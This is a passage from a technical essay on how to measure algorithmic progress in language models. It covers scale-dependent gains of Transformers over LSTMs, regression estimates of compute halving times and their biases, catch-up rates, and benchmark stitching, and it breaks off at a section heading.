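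Even these two gains involve some extrapolation. The Transformer's compute in the first row is below 10¹⁶ FLOPs, where the fitted results begin. The LSTM's compute in the second row is probably more than the largest LSTM run used, which was roughly 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token. When Gundlach and colleagues read the first gain directly from individual training runs, they got 5.9 instead of 7.9.

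The curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOPs, and if the fits held below that point, the LSTM would be the better method there. Other work also suggests that large-scale methods can look poor in small tests. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call such improvements compute-dependent in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The ones they tested made a small language model worse but matched the baseline in a larger one. A laboratory that can afford only small experiments may therefore reject a method that would be much better at scale.

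Most of the later changes to the Transformer showed no such growth. Gundlach and colleagues altered one part of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer at a time and, following the first option on the list above, measured the gains at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version reached. The largest gain from a single change was 1.87-fold, which came from moving the step that rescales the network's internal signals. If the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 multiplied, the total would have been 3.55-fold, but the measured total was 1.33-fold. Combining small gains from separate experiments can therefore overstate the total improvement.

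The early and modern Transformers have nearly the same exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. This may be slightly inaccurate, because the rounded fits imply that the gain grows from about 1 at the scale of the experiments to about 2 at the scale of the large models of 2023.

### Extending the curves to 2023

The largest language models of 2023 lie far outside this range. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs as the typical compute of notable models that year, and estimate that all the improvements they consider made such a model 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. The total has three factors:

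- 352 for the change from LSTMs to early Transformers
- 3.7 for the corrected balance between network size and text that developers adopted around 2022
- 2.6 for improvements with a constant gain, including 2 for mixture-of-experts, a figure taken from other studies

The first two factors are scale-dependent improvements. Together they make up 1,309 of the 3,360, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

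The published fits roughly reproduce the 1,309-fold figure. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the early Transformer's curve, 74.9 · C^(−0.089), gives a loss 0.81 above 1.9. The LSTM's curve reaches that loss at about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is 1,400 times as much compute and more than 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25% to test how much the total depends on it. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs at its measured value, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the coefficient 39.7 fixed instead.

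The second range is much wider because the coefficient is the curve's value at one FLOP, so holding it fixed makes the curve pivot sixteen orders of magnitude away from the data. The gap between the predicted loss and 1.9 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs then changes by about 25%, from 3.4 to either 2.6 or 4.3, which contradicts the experiment. The range from 485 to 35,860 is therefore the one to use. It still assumes that the curve stays straight on logarithmic axes all the way, and no LSTM run at these sizes can show whether it does.

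Some evidence supports the first part of the extrapolation. For 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the curves give a gain of about 77-fold. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of 20- to 50-fold from published translation systems, using real training runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs. Their lower figure comes from a Transformer that used 23 times less compute than an older system and did at least as well, so it is a lower bound and is compatible with 77. No similar check exists for 2023, because nobody was training large LSTMs by then.

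The total has also changed between versions. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 for the same years, which is twice the current figure but well within their own sensitivity range. In both versions, the conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale is more secure than the estimate of the gain's size, because that conclusion held throughout the sensitivity tests.

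Someone could test the extrapolation by training LSTMs with more compute. A run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs is smaller than the largest that developers now carry out, but an LSTM must process each text one token at a time, which makes it hard to spread the work over many chips. LSTM runs of 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOPs would be far cheaper and would show whether the curve stays straight for another two or three orders of magnitude.

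### The same models against different baselines

As the first section showed, the gain of mixture-of-experts Transformers grows by about 63% a year against LSTMs but by 0% against ordinary, or dense, Transformers. The growth against LSTMs follows from the exponents of the two curves. Dividing one curve by the other gives a gain proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute, so a model with ten times the compute has about 2.4 times the gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute of notable models. At that rate, the rounded exponents give growth in the gain of 73% a year, a little above the reported 63%.

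*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes the same effect with an example. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then keep building larger models but invent nothing new. Suppose also that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large in 2025 as in 2018. A study with the LSTM as its baseline would find a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, or about 39% a year, even though the algorithms had not changed.

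The tenfold improvement in this example is real in the sense that, without the Transformer, the compute of 2025 would have produced a much worse model. But the yearly rate of 63% is not a rate of invention, and it would drop to zero at once if compute stopped growing.

This matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs by law. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers one such proposal, with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOPs. Its proponents also want to restrict research on algorithms, because they assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year. If much of that fall depended on ever larger training runs, a cap would stay effective for longer than they expect, and there would be less need to restrict research. Forethought also argues that letting compute grow makes it harder to hold back algorithms,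 because good algorithms stand out more clearly from their rivals at larger scales and researchers are more likely to find them.

Both arguments assume the past pattern will continue, and two scale-dependent changes are a small sample. Forethought also concedes that no one ultimately cares about pretraining loss. Training models to reason by rewarding correct answers has greatly improved them since 2023, but no study has yet measured how the improvement from this training changes with compute.

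The old baseline suits historical questions, such as how much of the progress since 2012 came from better methods. The best current method is a better baseline for forecasts, because future developers will start from it. A study that reports rates from both baselines shows how much of the apparent progress comes from scale.

### Objections to the experiments

The experiments were tiny. At a loss of 5.3, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many of the innovations they study were first explored at only slightly larger scales. That answers the objection that their ablations are unrepresentative of the research at the time, but it does little to support an extrapolation that depends on how LSTMs would behave with a hundred million times more training compute.

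The choice of LSTM is a related weakness. One layer worked best at the sizes tested, but a developer with 10²⁵ FLOPs would be unlikely to train a single enormous layer. The compute requirement of recurrent networks in general is the least that any version would need, and another design might outperform the one-layer network at larger sizes. If so, the 3,360 figure is too high. It could also be too low, because the experiments used texts of only 128 tokens, which gave the Transformer little chance to use distant context.

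The effect of tuning is harder to assess. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could shrink the gap or even change the slopes. They cite the example of SGD, a simple training algorithm that researchers long considered much worse than its successor Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made it nearly as good. To support their Transformer fits, they note that their exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found by another study with the same tokens. They have no comparable check for the LSTM exponent, which matters most, because very little has been published on how LSTMs scale. Researchers never gave LSTMs the years of attention they spent finding good ways to scale Transformers.

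The treatment of mixture-of-experts has drawn the most specific criticism. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense Transformers grows with compute, one finding a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOPs and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In a comment on MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a reader derives smaller gains from a 2025 study, 3-fold when an eighth of the network is active and 6-fold when a thirty-second is. The reader suggests that other comparisons find less because they give both kinds of model the same number of tokens per active parameter, when a mixture-of-experts model needs several times as many as a dense one to make the best use of its compute.

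Gundlach and colleagues chose a gain of 2 as a cautious value from several earlier comparisons. They accept that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but place them after 2023, where their study ends. This is a fair defence of the historical total, but a weaker one of the 0% growth against dense Transformers, which they extend to 2028. If the gain rises with compute, that rate is above zero, although the general point about baselines still stands. A gain of 7 instead of 2 would also raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800. But if the gain rises with compute, the two larger estimates, 20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 7 at 10²², can't both be right for the same design.

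Gundlach and colleagues may also have missed improvements that help at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold over seven years. The Transformer was already standard in 2019, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain this fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient software and 8 to better data.

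Only the factor of 5 is directly comparable with the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and it agrees fairly well with their finding of small gains. But the breakdown is a guess, and it doesn't explain a 700-fold improvement from algorithms alone. An earlier estimate from published models was 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023, which is 6.5 times the total that Gundlach and colleagues found. They did no experiments on data, which could account for much of the difference.

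### Undefined and infinite gains

If an old method levels off before reaching the target, no amount of compute will get it there, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. People sometimes call the gain infinite, which would make effective compute infinite too.

An infinite figure carries very little information. It would be the same for every model past the old method's limit, so a small model just past that limit would have the same effective compute as one trained with a million times more compute. It also would not show that the new method is much better. Take the old method from the example in the previous section, with an error of 12 + 40/√C percent, and a new one with 11.9 + 40/√C. To reach 22% error, the new method needs 2% less compute. At 12%, its gain is infinite because the old method never reaches that level, but the new method needs 160,000 units of compute to get there,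 about 10,000 times what either method needs for 22%.

The limit may also come from hardware rather than the method. Koch and colleagues describe a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver could handle when it became public in 2008. In 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and modern solvers on a larger machine take 16.5 hours. They call the change from unsolvable to solvable "infinite progress". But the suitable algorithms needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had in 2008, so at least part of the obstacle was hardware.

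To show that a method has levelled off, researchers need to see it fail with larger networks, more data and fresh tuning. A single training run that flattens isn't enough, because a bigger network might keep improving. Some methods can't level off in principle. For example, exhaustive search would eventually solve any mixed-integer program with finitely many possibilities, so the gain over it is finite but far too large to measure.

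The LSTM shows how hard it is to tell a finite gain from an infinite one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that LSTMs and Transformers both approach a loss of 1.9, and their fits for each kind of network gave values close to that. But their largest LSTMs only got down to a loss of about 4.8, well above the 2023 target of about 2.7. A curve that levelled off at 2.8, with an exponent of 0.094, would stay within about 0.004 of the published LSTM curve between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs, too close for experiments of this size to tell them apart reliably. The LSTM needs about 1,400 times the early Transformer's compute to reach the target on the published curve, but would never reach it on the alternative curve.

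When a gain is undefined, the practical solution is usually to change the baseline to the earliest method that can reach the target. Effective compute is then finite again and can be used to rank the newer models. Multiplying gains from before and after the change would have the same flaw as chaining the CPLEX releases, where the product depended on which problems each comparison left out.

A forecaster has to treat a true plateau differently from a large efficiency gain. If the old method needs 1,000 times more compute to reach the target, growth in compute will eventually supply it, and a better method only brings the date forward. If the old method can never reach the target, the date depends on when someone finds a method that can, and it can't be predicted from estimates of future compute.

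## Estimating requirements from published models

Retraining an old method is expensive, and the experiments are usually small. A cheaper approach is to collect published models, record each one's training compute, score and release date, and infer how fast the compute requirement fell. Most yearly rates that people quote for language models come from such records.

### Two procedures

The simpler procedure is to fix a score and find, for each date, the model that has reached it with the least compute so far. If the compute of those models is plotted against time on a logarithmic scale, the slope of a line fitted to them gives the yearly rate at which the compute requirement falls.

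The other procedure fits an equation to all the models at once, with compute and release date as inputs and performance as the output. Researchers then calculate how much extra compute would give the same improvement as a release date one year later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that measured inputs don't explain. Better training data, for example, counts as progress in methods unless the equation includes it.

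The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. About 231 had enough information to use. The preferred equation is, in simplified form,

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−α′t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−β′t)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The exponents α and β measure how much larger networks and more data help, while α′ and β′ measure how much a later date helps. A year's progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(α′/α) and D by e^(β′/β). Since training compute is about 6ND, this is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(α′/α + β′/β).

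The preprint's estimates are 0.068 for α, 0.004 for α′, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for β′. The yearly rate is 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040, or about 0.96, so the compute requirement halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

They also extrapolated the trend to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Over nine years, small differences in the halving time greatly change the total.

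| Halving time (months) | Where the figure comes from | Fall per year | Fall over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 | Preprint, slow end of the interval | 1.8-fold | 190-fold |
| 8.4 | Preprint, preferred equation | 2.7-fold | 7,400-fold |
| 7.5 | Conference version, all equations combined | 3.0-fold | 22,000-fold |
| 6.1 | Conference version, preferred equation | 3.9-fold | 210,000-fold |
| 4.5 | Preprint, fast end of the interval | 6.3-fold | 17 million-fold |

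No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, as Ho and colleagues point out themselves.

The abstract of the conference version by Ho and colleagues gives a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a 1.5-fold to 64-fold reduction per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, still gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold per year, which matches the preprint's narrower interval.

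Ho and colleagues also tried the simpler procedure and found that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher halved every 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months, respectively. They rely on the equation partly because the simpler procedure's results depend so much on the chosen performance level. But the loss ranges for Megatron-LM (2.87 to 3.06) and GPT-2 (2.79 to 2.93) overlap, so the difference between their halving times is probably mostly noise from having few models.

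### Why methods and scale are hard to separate

Developers adopted better methods and larger compute budgets in the same years, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Suppose that loss falls by about 10% a year while compute grows 4-fold, and that loss is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −a. Effective compute must then grow by a factor of e^(0.10/a) each year. If a is 0.05, effective compute grows 7.4-fold, and better methods account for a factor of 1.8. If a is 0.03, it grows 28-fold, and better methods account for a factor of 7. Both values of a fit the data equally well if every model's compute is on the trend for its date. Only models that are unusually large or small for their date can be used to tell which value is right.

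Those unusual models are not a random sample, according to Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers can test their methods in small experiments before they decide how much compute and data to use. Whitfill concentrates on data and writes the true relation as

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β′t − βε

where ε is how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that date. Ho and colleagues' equation leaves ε out. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data. The estimate of β is then too high and the rate of progress, β′/β, too low. But a developer with better methods might use less data because its model is already ahead. In that case β comes out too low, and progress looks too fast.

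Whitfill finds both cases plausible and simulates them with the dates and dataset sizes from the original study. When true progress is 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between ε and ln D gives an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gives 93%. Both estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumes methods vary between developers.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate it at 0.04. Dividing β′ by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes progress about nine times slower. The halving time goes from 8.4 months to more than six years and, because growth is exponential, the 22,000-fold gain shrinks to 3-fold. So small a gain is hard to believe, since the Transformer alone cut the compute for translation by at least 20-fold in Sanderson and colleagues' comparison. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure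 a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

Whitfill's equations suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, because a bias in β also changes the estimate of β′. If selection were the only cause, the true β′ would be 0.036 − 0.33g, where g is the yearly growth in ln D. This value is negative if training sets grow by more than about 12% a year, and a negative β′ would mean that methods were getting worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth at 2.5-fold a year.

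Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOPs, where scaling curves with quite different exponents look similar. Another possible reason is that the experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss above the irreducible level, while their preferred equation has no irreducible level. If that part were a quarter of the total loss, an exponent of 0.37 would look like 0.09. Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they added an irreducible level, but they could not estimate that level well from their data. Selection bias may still matter, but nobody has measured its direction or size.

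### Both procedures on the same models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied both procedures to models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted them for guessing. Their regression covers 809 models and includes compute, release period and developer, the last to control for lasting differences between the main developers. They estimated that the compute requirement fell 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

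The fall is much larger when measured by the models that used the least compute. The least compute used by any major developer to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

Which model needs the least compute at any date depends on progress across the whole field, the advantages of its developer, and the peculiarities of the model itself. In the regression, about half of the 50-fold fall comes from shared progress and half from Nvidia's advantage over Google. Developers differ in efficiency by up to 61-fold. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

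Because of this spread, the lowest compute requirement falls as more models come out, even without any progress. If efficiencies follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread that Mertens and colleagues found, the most efficient of 100 models will typically need about a quarter of the compute that the most efficient of 10 needs.

The regression's estimate of the gain also depends on the sample. The gain is 10^(p/c), where p is the effect of the later period and c is the effect of ten times more compute. Mertens and colleagues report the 7.5-fold gain for the full sample, and the other gains in the table follow from their coefficients for smaller samples.

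| Models included | Number | c | p | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, lower half by compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, upper half by compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51-fold |

The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold gains are not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The 51-fold gain could reflect scale-dependent improvements, but much of it comes from the low value of c. If c were 0.885, the value from all major developers, the gain would be 8-fold. Errors in the compute figures tend to push c down, and for several of the largest proprietary models those figures are outsiders' guesses.

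A third way of using published models finds less progress on most benchmarks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the score that the best models reach at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, these limits, when fitted to earlier models, also held for later ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. The least compute used to reach a given score could still have fallen steeply, because a few exceptional models above the limit would barely affect this estimate but would determine the line through the models that used the least compute.

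### Catching up with an existing model

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match a capability falls 16-fold to about 60-fold per year after some model first reaches it. These rates include the help that later developers get from existing models, for example by training new models on their outputs (*distillation*), so they are a good guide to how quickly capabilities spread but not to how quickly researchers invent better methods.

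Scher checked the result against two models from the same developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with one-eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 46-fold a year. But it generated about seven times as much text when answering the test questions, so extra compute during use offset some of the saving in training.

The second section mentioned a reader who blamed two models for the high rates. These were Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute, so almost any later model would look like a great improvement on them. The reader withdrew the claim after Scher reran the analysis without them. At scores of 30, 35 and 40, where neither model affects the estimate, the compute required fell between 16-fold and 26-fold a year. The reader also suggested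 reporting catch-up with inefficient leaders separately from catch-up with efficient ones, which still seems right.

Missing models are a bigger problem at low scores. GPT-4 scored 21.5, but the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 all start with it because Scher had no compute estimates for earlier, weaker models. Those lines probably start too high. Using only the most reliable compute estimates reduces the estimated fall at a score of 10 from 70-fold a year to 1.2-fold, although the median across all score levels drops only to 13-fold.

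A line through only two models can give a badly wrong yearly rate. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were released one month apart, and the 5-fold difference between them became an absurd 240 million-fold a year. The yearly rate is the ratio raised to the power 12/m, where m is the number of months between the models. The same 5-fold difference would give 25-fold a year for models released six months apart and 2.2-fold for models released two years apart. A difference between two developers can therefore produce almost any rate, even if neither is making progress. The 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found would still look like progress of 6.4-fold a year between two models released two years apart.

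### Similar rates for different things

Epoch AI's 2026 review found that the ranges of published estimates for how fast requirements fall ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and led the 2024 study, calls Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still believes that requirements fall several-fold each year, partly because different approaches all allow for such rates. A comparison of two models supports this view. The small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a knowledge test, and Ho derives a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year from the difference.

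The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share many compute estimates and nearly all have trouble separating the effects of methods from those of scale. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a rate of about 3.5-fold a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate, but the study bases the effect of extra compute on only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

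Some of the rates that seem to agree don't even measure the same quantity. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes considers three of them:

- Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, from the study by Ho and colleagues
- a guess of about 4-fold a year, or a halving every 6 months, by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive
- a fall of about 3-fold a year in the cost of running models of fixed quality, after adjusting for cheaper hardware

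Byrnes argues that much of the first rate reflects the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs described in the previous section. Amodei's figure might include work that only keeps larger clusters running efficiently. For example, a company's utilisation might drop from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, until its engineers restore it to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, and all the new chips as compute growth, would count the same improvement twice. The third rate is for running models, not training them, and Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation.

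Byrnes admits that the explanation of Amodei's figure is speculative. One reader objected to the first explanation because the data after 2018 include models of different sizes from different dates, which should in principle let an equation separate the effect of scale from that of methods. But the reader added that compute and date are so strongly correlated that the results are very noisy. Byrnes's general point holds either way, since the cost of using a model and the cost of training one can fall at the same rate for unrelated reasons.

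Researchers still pool such figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the language-model rate with one for image recognition and one for the price of running models. It treats the similarity of the training and running rates as agreement between two measurements of the same efficiency. If Byrnes is right about distillation, the pooled figure mixes different quantities and its apparent precision is misleading.

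### When published models are enough

Published models are the right evidence for how soon a capability came to require less compute. A regulator who wants to know when a small company could match today's best model should count distillation, borrowed ideas and everything else that makes matching it easier. Estimates from these models mainly require reliable compute figures and enough models at each score.

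Comparing paradigms is harder because it requires knowing how much compute the old method would have needed. This can be estimated from published models if several developers used each method, at similar model sizes and in the same years, and the models were scored on the same test. The gain also has to be large compared with the differences among models that use the same method.

LSTMs and Transformers come close to meeting these conditions. Ho and colleagues had 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. They added a term for the Transformer to their equation and estimated the architecture's gain at 6.6-fold for a budget of 10²² FLOPs, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 28.2. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a 352-fold gain at nearly the same scale. Ho and colleagues' equation gives both kinds of network the same exponents, so it can't show an advantage that comes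 from a steeper curve. They also tried equations with exponents that change over time, which predicted the data nearly as well. We therefore can't tell from the published models whether the Transformer's gain grows with scale.

New training runs are necessary when developers abandoned the old method before reaching the sizes of interest, or when the two scaling curves may have different slopes. Whitfill suggests assigning compute or methods at random, or finding an event that changed how much compute developers had without changing their methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, but an export ban is less suitable because developers who expect a lasting shortage have a reason to improve their methods. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence.

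Researchers could also combine experiments with published models. They could train each method at several sizes to measure how its performance scales with compute, then use the resulting scaling exponents to interpret the published models. This would cost far less than retraining every old system at full size. It would work best with many families of models, including some that use the old paradigm.

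## Comparing across benchmarks that saturate and are replaced

Published scores can show how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new one only if both were scored on the same test. After a paradigm change, they often share no useful test, because few tests are both easy enough for the old systems and hard enough for the new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives two examples. GPT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a 2024 set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both answer nearly everything correctly on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, although o3 is well ahead of o1.

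### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance would produce on a test of that size. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), and a value near 1 means that the leading models are too close to tell apart. The index was at least 0.7 on 29 of the benchmarks and at least 0.9 on 14. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

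The count of 29 depends on a convention. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. Under the convention, the test counts as having 100 questions, so the gap is well within chance and the index is 0.82. With all 10,000 questions, the gap is clear and the index is practically zero. When the researchers used the full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

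The index also doesn't measure whether the leading models are near the ceiling. They could all be stuck at 30%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and a new paradigm might separate them again. Larger tests were less prone to saturation than small ones. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks did so, too few to settle the matter.

### Benchmark stitching

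*Benchmark stitching* puts models that took different tests on one statistical scale. The equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is high if a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

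The equation allows for saturation because the function σ is S-shaped and flattens at both ends. With a slope of 1, a model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and 73% if it is one unit above. Models five and seven units above the difficulty are also two units apart, but they score 99.3% and 99.9%.

The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models help little in comparing one benchmark with another.

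The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predicted scores stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different numbering.

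### Linking two models through a third

In this invented example, an old model took only Test 1, a new model took only Test 2, and a model from the years between took both.

| Model | Score on Test 1 | Score on Test 2 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| Linking | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | not taken | 73% | 5 |

If Test 1 has a difficulty of 0 and both tests have a slope of 1, a model that scores s on a test of difficulty D has capability D + ln(s / (1 − s)). The old model's capability is then ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1, and the linking model's is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. The linking model's 12% on Test 2 puts it 2 units below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 4. The new model is 1 unit above that, at 5, so it leads the old model by 6 units. Giving both models the same test would have shown much less, because the equation predicts 99.3% for the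 new model on Test 1 and 0.7% for the old one on Test 2.

One linking model isn't enough to estimate the slope of Test 2, which the example assumed to be 1. If the slope were 2, the test's difficulty would be 3, the new model would be at 3.5, and its lead would be 4.5 units instead of 6. A second linking model makes it possible to estimate the slope. If that model scored 95% on Test 1, it should score about 26% on Test 2 with a slope of 1 and about 47% with a slope of 2.

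Linking models are most useful when they score in the middle range of both tests. If the linking model had scored 89% instead of 88% on Test 1, the new model's estimated capability would rise by 0.1. A change from 98% to 99% would raise it by 0.7.

### From capability to compute

A lead in capability is not yet a compute-equivalent gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts one into the other with the equation

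C = k·ln F + b

F is the training compute in FLOPs, k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so the researchers estimated k from how capability rises with compute within each family. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, and the average k was 0.168.

They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable. If C stays fixed, that rise lowers ln F by 0.297 / 0.168 a year, so the compute requirement falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

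This result roughly agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate that compute grows 5-fold a year. The most capable models gained 0.55 units a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 for the effect of more compute. With k at 0.168, that corresponds to compute growth of 4.5-fold a year.

But the 6-fold figure depends heavily on k, as the results for each family show.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
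|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k affects the answer twice. It attributes less of the improvement to compute, so b has to rise faster, and the formula then divides that rise by a smaller number. The researchers are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. (The rounded inputs for that family give 28-fold, which shows how much the third digit of k matters.)

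Other ways of estimating the rate on the same capability scale give different results. When the researchers estimated k from all models with known compute, it rose to 0.22, and the yearly fall was only 2.7-fold. That k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute. A regression on compute and release date gave a yearly fall of 20-fold. A direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave yearly falls of between 2-fold and 400-fold, depending on the level of capability.

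Choosing a different unit for the capability scale wouldn't change the compute result, because doubling every capability doubles both k and the rise in b. The result would change if the scale stretched some distances more than others. For example, if it exaggerated the distances between the most capable models by a tenth, but not those between Llama models, the true gain would be 0.50 units a year instead of 0.55. The part due to better methods would then drop from about 0.30 to 0.25, and the yearly fall in compute would be 4.4-fold instead of 6-fold.

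The equation also assumes that one k fits every method, which makes the old and new scaling curves parallel. The Llama families are all Transformers without later training in step-by-step reasoning, and models with that training may gain more from each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers acknowledge that k can change but say they lacked the data to test for this.

Errors in the compute figures also affect b. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. If an estimate is double the true figure, b comes out 0.12 too low, equivalent to about five months of progress in methods.

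### When the links are weak

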